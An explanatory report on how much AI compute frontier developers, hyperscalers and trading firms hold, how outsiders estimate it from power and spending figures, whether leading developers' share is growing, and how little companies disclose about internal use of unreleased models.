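# Private concentration of AI chips, energy and computing power, and the secrecy of internal AI use

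## What is the worry, and what must be known to judge it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train, run and research AI models. Most of it belongs to companies, not states. AI developers, cloud providers and some trading firms compete hard for it, and they devote part of what they get to models that nobody outside the company can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that such models could lead to an "undetected and unconstrained accumulation of power".

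In its broadest form the worry is that private firms could absorb a large part of the world's AI chips, electricity and data-centre space without telling anyone, and gain power by it. That sentence contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Private firms are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute.
2. They need not say so.
3. Much of that compute serves models that only the firms themselves use.
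4. All this gives them a power that others cannot check.

If a company quadruples its computing power in a year when the world total triples, its share rises by a third, but if it only triples its computing power, its share stays the same. Testing the opening claim therefore requires the company's total and the world's total at two dates, in the same unit. Whether companies must publish these totals is a separate question from whether they do, since they sometimes publish figures that no rule requires. Testing the claim about in-house models requires a breakdown of how companies use their computing power, which is much harder to get than a count of chips. The claim about power could be false even if the earlier claims were true, since a company might own a vast hidden fleet of chips, use it only to choose which advertisements to show, and have no more political influence than before.

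The word "private" has two meanings in this debate. Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet are private in the sense that no government owns them, although anyone can buy their stock. OpenAI is also privately held, which means its stock does not trade on any exchange. The claim about growing shares of chips, energy and computing power covers both kinds of company, while the claim about silence on internal AI use matters most for the privately held ones.

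### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a model. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A single chip is of little use for a large model, so companies wire thousands together in data centres, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and fast network links.

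Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data and repeatedly correcting it. Inference is running the trained model, whether to translate a letter for a customer or to write code for the developer's own engineers. Research takes up much of the remaining capacity, and outsiders easily overlook it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the work that comes before a final training run: experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing which ideas work, and training whole models that the company never releases.

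They give figures for three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is small, and the figures measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final runs' share of the calculations was probably higher. Still, someone who knows how much compute went into a released model knows only a small part of what its developer spent on research.

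### Counting compute in chips, watts and dollars

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. The research group Epoch AI, which supplies many of the public estimates in this field, converts every fleet into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the rule:

H100-equivalents = (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's) × number of chips

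"Eight-bit" is a low-precision number format that suits much AI arithmetic and lets a chip work faster. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

The unit measures a fleet's rated peak speed, and real work falls well short of that. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training runs at between 15% and 35% of a chip's peak speed. The figure depends on memory, network links and the skill of the engineers, so two fleets with the same rated speed can differ by a factor of two in useful output.

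Developers rarely publish their chip counts, so analysts often have to estimate them from electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combined this figure with chip specifications and a guess at the mix of old and new chips to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. A data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so confusing the two makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about two. Newer chips also do more with each watt, so computing power can grow faster than power capacity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold.

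Researchers can also estimate a company's chip fleet from its spending. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, and when Epoch AI divided that by plausible hourly prices for a chip, it got a broadly similar fleet. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. But prices change (the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026), and committed money may not yet have paid for working chips. Reported totals can also differ widely, as they did in two *Fortune* articles on Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the company's commitments at between $542 billion and $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750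 billion if chip leases are included. Some of these contracts run for up to twenty years.

All of these units measure capacity or its cost. The size of one training run is a different kind of quantity, a total number of arithmetic operations, and Denain and Wu turn it into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. With their figures for Nvidia's H800 chip and hourly prices between $1.50 and $3, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $12 million to $56 million. The estimate varies almost fivefold because nobody outside the company knows the inputs.

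### Who lends, who owns, who rents, who decides

Suppose an investment fund lends $2 billion to a neocloud, one of the newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that buy AI chips largely with borrowed money and rent them out. The neocloud buys chips with the loan and rents them to an AI company for three years. The AI company's research managers decide each week what the chips will run. The fund is the financier, the neocloud is the owner, and the AI company is both the renter and the user, meaning the one that decides what the chips compute. Adding together the fund's "investment in AI compute", the neocloud's fleet and the AI company's capacity would count the same chips three times.

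Epoch AI keeps separate estimates for this reason. It counts a rented chip under the cloud company that supplies it when estimating ownership, and under the developer when estimating use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that chips Google rents to Anthropic do not count towards Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. Ownership itself is loosely defined. A technology company may own a data centre jointly with outside investors, often through a separate company set up for the purpose, or it may own the site outright but have pledged it as security for a loan. Epoch AI informally attributes such sites to whichever company it judges to control the computing power, and advises against using the figures for financial analysis.

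The company that rents chips can also be different from the one that uses them. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, and OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not control the machines. Google DeepMind uses chips that its parent company owns and allots to it, rather than renting from an outside company.

These distinctions matter for the claim about power because each role gives a different kind of control over the chips. In May 2026 SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, agreed to rent data-centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic decides what runs on those chips, but SpaceX could end its access by giving that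 notice. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rent it computing power, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders.

To depend less on them, Anthropic now plans data centres of its own. But outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing power from these partners for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. A company reported to be "building" data centres may therefore be leasing computing power from others.

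### Internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what should count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it almost the same way and distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet put to work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that "exclusively" makes the definition too narrow. They argue that if a company's engineers use a model to write the training code for its successor, outsiders have the same reasons to ask how closely the model is supervised, whether or not customers can use it too. Their definition covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research, evaluating other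 models or maintaining core infrastructure. They prefer the term unreleased models for those that outsiders cannot use.

Their objection is sound, and we lose nothing by keeping both ideas. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use.

The difference between them changes what would prove the claim about in-house models. The strong form of the worry depends on how much Anthropic spends on running unreleased models. Citing the company's prospectus, Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion covers experiments and the training of models that Anthropic may later sell, as well as any running of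 models by its own staff. Most of the spending therefore goes to work customers never see directly, but the amount spent on running unreleased models can't be worked out from these figures.

Outsiders have few ways to learn about a company's internal AI use. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company releases a model, users report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens when a model is used only internally, and the company chooses what information to disclose.

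### What a privately held company can keep to itself

*Public Companies*, a guide from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a company must report regularly if it sells securities to the public, if its investor base grows past a certain size or if it registers voluntarily. Such a company must file annual and quarterly reports, certified by its chief executive and finance chief, and must report certain events when they happen, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies report every six months instead of every three, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A private company that meets none of these conditions does not have to file these reports.

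Anthropic shows the difference, because it went public in the autumn of 2026. Before that, one of the few figures for its data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 was an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo from its rival OpenAI. SpaceX disclosed the price of its deal with Anthropic in May because it was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its customers. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not yet gone public; Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, put OpenAI's listing in 2027.

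Buyers of Anthropic's shares got access to its financial accounts but little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses the majority of the board.

A stock-market listing also does not guarantee that outsiders can count a company's chips. Epoch AI describes its estimates as especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both belong to companies that have been listed for years, but those companies divide their chips among AI research, advertising systems and other uses, and do not publish the split. OpenAI is still privately held but has disclosed its data-centre capacity for three years running.

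## How much AI compute do the leading AI companies use, and is their share growing?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, around five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost four million of those came from its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has fallen over time. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Grunewald and Fist estimate at more than 100,000 in 2024. Including them would barely change China's share, since the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

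The hyperscalers' lead may not keep widening. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

The hyperscalers also rent out much of the computing power they own, so ownership is a poor guide to who decides what the chips are used for. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

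### Who uses the chips

OpenAI's share of the world's compute depends on how many of the AI chips sold are already installed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips can wait weeks or months for installation. If the typical wait is three months, about 16 million were working, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of them. If it is six months, about 12 million were working, and OpenAI had 14%. Epoch AI uses roughly this method to reach its range of 10% to 15%.

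Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave newer estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The table combines them with the 2024 estimates in Epoch AI's documentation. Fleet sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
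| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI, which SpaceX bought. The five developers' combined compute slightly more than quadrupled in a year, from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled over the same period. The five developers' share of all AI chips sold therefore rose from about 22% to about 31%, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 9% to about 15%.

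The five companies had a higher share of the chips in operation. Their share at the end of 2025 was about 38% assuming a three-month wait for installation, and close to half assuming a six-month wait. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half.

According to the best public figures, the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute grew in 2025, but Epoch AI warns against reading a stable trend into a single year. The rest goes to smaller AI companies, people running freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend posts and adverts, among other uses.

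### How outsiders reach these numbers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates AI compute from the sales of five chip suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most of them, researchers divide the company's reported AI chip revenue by estimates of the average chip price to estimate how many chips were sold.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI checks these estimates against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that had still been true in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia's chips than the year before,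 which is hard to believe during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

For users, the best evidence is often electricity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts, which is 1,900 megawatts. A simplified version of the conversion to chips goes like this:

1. A server with H100 chips needs 1,275 watts per chip. Other computing equipment in the building adds about 14%, which makes 1,453 watts.
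2. A chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis, but does the work of 2.53 H100s.
3. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that it matches what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. That gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell.
4. Such a bundle needs 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts and counts as 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents. One megawatt therefore supports about 946 H100-equivalents.
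5. 1,900 × 946 ≈ 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's full model also allows for older chips that do less work per watt, and its central estimate is 1.74 million.

Every input here is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range of plausible values, picks a value at random from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5%. That range reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but people still have to choose the input ranges. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. If the figure also includes cooling and the rest of the building, OpenAI had only a little over one million H100-equivalents.

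Where a company has published no power figure, spending can stand in for it. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, the calculation is:

$3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The $3.58 billion is an estimate of Anthropic's spending rate at that time, based on press reports of its total bills for 2024 and 2025. When Epoch AI applies the same method to OpenAI, it gets 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, it gets 506,000, compared with a power-based estimate of 384,000.

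Some evidence comes from individual data centres. Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicates that Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's data centres near Memphis, still had about 110,000 chips in January 2026. SpaceX's share prospectus gives the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and 2 as about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held some 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, with the computing power of 470,000 H100s. Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere, so its total must be well above that.

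Epoch AI cites court testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Chips are delivering more computing power per dollar, so OpenAI's computing power should more than triple if it spends that much.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how two large companies divide their chips internally. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's working fleet of about 3.42 million H100-equivalents. Half of it serves the cloud business, which includes business customers who use DeepMind's own Gemini models, and half serves everything else. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

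3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

Google has confirmed the even split, but the 35% and the 57% involve a lot of guesswork. DeepMind could plausibly have anywhere from a third to two thirds of Google's compute. Epoch AI calls its own figure for Meta "vibe-sy", and part of the evidence is offhand remarks that industry commentators made on a podcast.

The estimate for Anthropic has a different weakness. It rests mainly on the memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips, but Epoch AI can't say how much of the gap this explains.

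Counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise OpenAI's compute total by up to about 25%. The case for including them has weakened because OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue in April 2026.

The finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew faster than the world total in 2025 still holds. The ranking of the five companies is less certain, since DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI (2026) also covers only American developers so far, and its figures for users stop at the end of 2025. Much has changed since then, and SpaceX, for example, now rents chips to both Anthropic and Google.

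### How long can the share keep growing?

Epoch AI gives a simple example. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and that their computing power grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold. After t years their share is:

share = 0.2 × (4/3)^t

If the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their combined share doubles in about 2.4 years and passes 80% within five. To grow this fast, they would need a share of each year's new compute that is one and a half times their share of the stock at the start of that year, because they would add three times what they had while the world added twice what it had.

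| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | 112% | 126% |

The sixth year is impossible, and the fifth is barely credible, because the two companies would have to take almost every new AI chip in the world. The result also depends heavily on how fast the world total grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. With that rate in place of 3, the share takes 3.6 years to double and reaches only 52% after five years.

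As the two companies run out of compute to take over from others, their growth must slow to the industry's rate unless the whole industry speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that to sustain fourfold growth, spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this could happen only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The two companies may also reach the limit well before they hold 100% of the world's compute, since other customers have already reserved much of it under long contracts.

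### Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028

In the best-known forecast of a majority share, Dylan Patel predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable computing power by late 2028. Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, made the prediction in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

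Patel says that OpenAI started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each will end the year with more than 5. By his count, they are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026, and contracts already signed will give them 40% to 50% of what the world adds in 2027. His figures are in gigawatts and Epoch AI's example is in computing power, but the two trajectories look very similar.

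His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, extended the trend to about 100 gigawatts for the two companies combined at the end of 2028. Dylan Patel replied that the companies would need to take 70% to 80% of all the compute added that year, and called this "a very aggressive goal".

He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to a little over 200. By a rough calculation, if the two companies have 10 to 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and then take the shares he describes, they would finish 2028 with about 80 to 93 gigawatts, less than half of the world total.

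The forecast of a majority therefore depends on their chips being newer than average. Patel says the latest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If we count each watt installed from 2026 onwards as three older watts, the two companies would have roughly half of the world's computing power. If they take only half of the new compute in 2028, they would have about 40%. Either share would be very large for two companies, but they would have a majority only if nearly everything in the forecast turned out in their favour.

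### Why the leaders can outbid others

Patel bases his argument on comparing the rent for a megawatt of compute with the revenue it can earn. A megawatt usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year. He says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt.

If a rival with a weaker model can earn $20 million from the same megawatt, it has to stop bidding when the rent reaches that amount, whereas Anthropic can offer $25 million and still make a large profit. That profit then pays for more compute to train the next model, and if that model is again the best on the market, Anthropic can outbid its rivals again. Anthropic doesn't need to be more efficient than its rivals to do this, as long as customers will pay more for what it sells.

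Patel's main example is SpaceX, which built data centres for its own models and then rented capacity to Anthropic and Google. Patel puts the price at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. However, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with network delays and mismatched chips when linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX may have rented out the site partly because it was of limited use for its own models.

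Most compute still rents for much less than SpaceX charged. A typical cloud company needs a signed customer before lenders will finance its data centre, so it has to agree a price long before the chips are running. SpaceX and Meta can build first and sell later, when buyers are desperate. Patel expects most compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

The two companies' bidding also drives up the price of compute. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of new compute in 2028. When rents rise, Nvidia and the memory makers can raise their prices too, so part of the developers' profit goes to these suppliers.

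Patel sees several things that could slow or stop the trend. He stresses most that AI companies may not release their best models, either because they judge them unsafe or because governments object. An unreleased model brings in no customers, so revenue per megawatt stalls while competitors catch up. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much of their compute. Some American states are trying to restrict new data centres, and borrowing on this scale could push up interest rates.

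Patel knows this market well, but he also has a financial interest in it because his company, SemiAnalysis, sells research on it and helps AI companies find chips to rent.

### Why supply can't simply catch up

If a megawatt earns so much, one would expect chipmakers to build many more factories. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that an investment of about $6 billion in chip factories can produce one gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt generates about $100 billion in revenue a year. Even if half of that revenue goes to everyone else involved, the remainder from one gigawatt in one year would be about eight times the investment.

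Dylan Patel agrees that the money will eventually bring more supply, but thinks it will take years. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine costs about $400 million and contains mirrors made by Carl Zeiss, a German optics company. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of them a year by 2030. Carl Zeiss was slow to accept that the world would need even that many, because suppliers so far down the supply chain take a long time to change their plans in response to a shortage of AI compute.

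Patel said in an earlier interview that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips needs about 55,000 silicon wafers made with the newest process, 6,000 made with an older one, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Memory became a serious constraint in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned data centres because servers had become too expensive, which worsened the shortage of chips for rent.

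### Rents, and who gets outbid

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute each month. On its index, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many analysts had expected rents to fall because newer and better chips were arriving. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported a steeper rise for Blackwell chips, whose rent rose 48% in 60 days to $4.08 an hour in April.

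Small buyers faced shortages as well as high prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 chips of the H100's generation, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The market for rented computing power favours the largest AI companies. They sign four- or five-year contracts for at least 50 megawatts, enough to power about 24,000 of what were then Nvidia's newest chips. Cloud companies like these deals because a few of them can fill a data centre and lenders accept them as security. Startups and smaller AI laboratories usually rent for one to three years. The large developers left less capacity for them by renewing contracts on older chips, which kept those chips off the market, and by renting extra capacity on shorter terms. Some smaller companies responded by signing for more than four years and paying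 over 20% in advance.

Chip rents kept rising into the autumn. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026). Most contracts are private, so the exact level of rents is hard to determine. One measure put H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price in the same month was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

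The market showed its first clear signs of easing in late November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from the Chinese-language news feed SpaceX资讯 (2026), reports that SemiAnalysis told clients SpaceX had cut rents on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic and Google pay roughly the same for large groups, so small customers were no longer paying a scarcity premium. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for about $5 an hour. The rent for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October on an index of actual transactions.

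Parekh took this as an early warning of a chip glut, but Musk disagreed. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Prices that week were mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, another Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour. That is more than double Tunguz's April figure for Blackwell chips, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

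Lower rents for small groups of chips would help the startups that the shortage had shut out, but the leading developers' share could still be growing. Anthropic, for example, can return 50,000 old chips and still increase its share if it adds newer ones faster than the rest of the world does.

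## How much AI compute do trading firms and hedge funds have?

The largest trading firms now have tens of thousands of GPUs. Trading firms compete with AI developers for these chips. They build computer models that predict prices, trade on the predictions mostly with their own money, and keep the models to themselves. Hedge funds do similar work with money from outside investors.

Almost everything outsiders know about these fleets comes from the firms themselves or the press. In October 2026, McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* reviewed what nine firms said about their hardware on their websites and in job adverts. AI engineers increasingly choose employers by how much compute they offer, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*. The firms therefore have a reason to make their fleets sound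 big, but little reason to give exact numbers or describe what the chips do.

### Jane Street

Jane Street is one of the world's largest market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell securities and profit from the gap between the two prices. In May 2026 it gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a tour of one of its data centres in Texas. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* reports that the site has 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, or 72 per rack. If they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they have the computing power of about 10,200 H100s.

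Jane Street says in its job adverts that it has "tens of thousands" of high-end GPUs. A year earlier, eFinancialCareers had guessed 5,000. Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group, expects the number to reach hundreds of thousands before long and wants ten times as much computing power, according to 杨 in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*.

Much of this growth will come from rented chips. Earlier in 2026 Jane Street agreed to spend $6 billion on computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and also invested $1 billion in the company. In September it agreed to pay Crusoe, another cloud company, about $13 billion over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026).

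These contracts allow a rough estimate of what Jane Street will soon have:

1. If the CoreWeave contract also runs for five years, the two together cost $3.8 billion a year.
2. At the usual rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that pays for about 250 to 380 megawatts.
3. Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per Blackwell chip gives 121,000 to 182,000 chips.
4. Each does the work of 2.53 H100s, which makes about 307,000 to 460,000 H100-equivalents.

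Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and SpaceXAI had 615,000 a year later. If the estimate is right, a trading firm is renting as much computing power as a frontier developer had one or two years ago. The estimate depends on the rent, which neither side has published. At the $25 million to $40 million per megawatt that SpaceX reportedly charges, the same money would rent only 115,000 to 184,000 H100-equivalents.

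Jane Street may also build its own data centre. In June 2026 杨 relayed a Bloomberg report that the firm was talking to technology, cryptocurrency and financial companies about 100 to 200 megawatts of extra capacity. The talks were at an early stage, and the site and size were undecided. The firm wants the data centre to train its own models, whereas private equity funds build them as investments.

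The firm finances CoreWeave and is one of its customers. It also owns a stake in Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with the firm for chips.

### XTX Markets

XTX Markets is a British trading firm that forecasts the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments, including shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. In January 2025 it announced that it had over 25,000 GPUs (XTX Markets, 2025). With just over 250 employees, it had about 100 GPUs per person.

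XTX's figure of "over 25,000 GPUs" is probably out of date. McMurray found the firm still advertising it in October 2026, although its stated storage had grown from 650 to 1,000 petabytes.

XTX used to house its machines in other companies' data centres, but said in 2025 that its needs had "outgrown available leasing options". So it planned to spend more than €1 billion on a campus of five buildings in Kajaani, a town in northern Finland. The first building has 22.5 megawatts for computing equipment and is now running, as ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026) reported in November. The second should open in 2027 and the third in 2028. XTX has spent over €400 million so far.

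By Epoch AI's conversion rates, the first building's 22.5 megawatts could power about 21,000 H100-equivalents with a typical late-2025 mix of chips, or 27,000 if all the chips were Blackwells. The real number must be lower, since the building also houses storage. Datacenter Dynamics mentions reports that the whole campus could reach 250 megawatts. Five buildings like the first would need only about 113 megawatts, so the later ones would have to be larger or more densely packed.

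The best evidence about XTX's hardware comes from a lawsuit. In June 2026 its Finnish subsidiary sued the computer maker Dell over an order of 1,680 servers. XTX says Dell agreed to a price of $549 million and then raised it by as much as $70 million, according to Torro (2026), in *HS*. Dell blames the rising cost of components, and The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (2026) reports that Dell was unwilling to lose tens of millions of dollars on the sale. An Irish court was due to hear the case in December.

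The order works out to about $327,000 per server. If each server holds eight GPUs, as AI servers often do, XTX bought about 13,400 chips, more than half the number it advertises. The servers also cost far more than the building around them. Castrén & Snellman's *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets* (2025) values the main construction contract for the first data centre at about €100 million.

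### Hudson River Trading and the rest

Hudson River Trading describes its GPU fleet as "larger than most national labs" but gives no number. It became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 and signed a much larger contract in August. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) describes the August contract as a multi-year deal worth several billion dollars. McMurray lists Lambda, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as the firm's other suppliers, and cites a Bloomberg report that it has built a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, with chips cooled by water from a nearby fjord.

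Citadel Securities doesn't seem to have its own data centres. It signed a large contract with Google in 2024 and has since greatly increased its use of Google's TPUs. The firm told Bloomberg that the TPUs were four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper, but this comparison means little without knowing which chips it meant.

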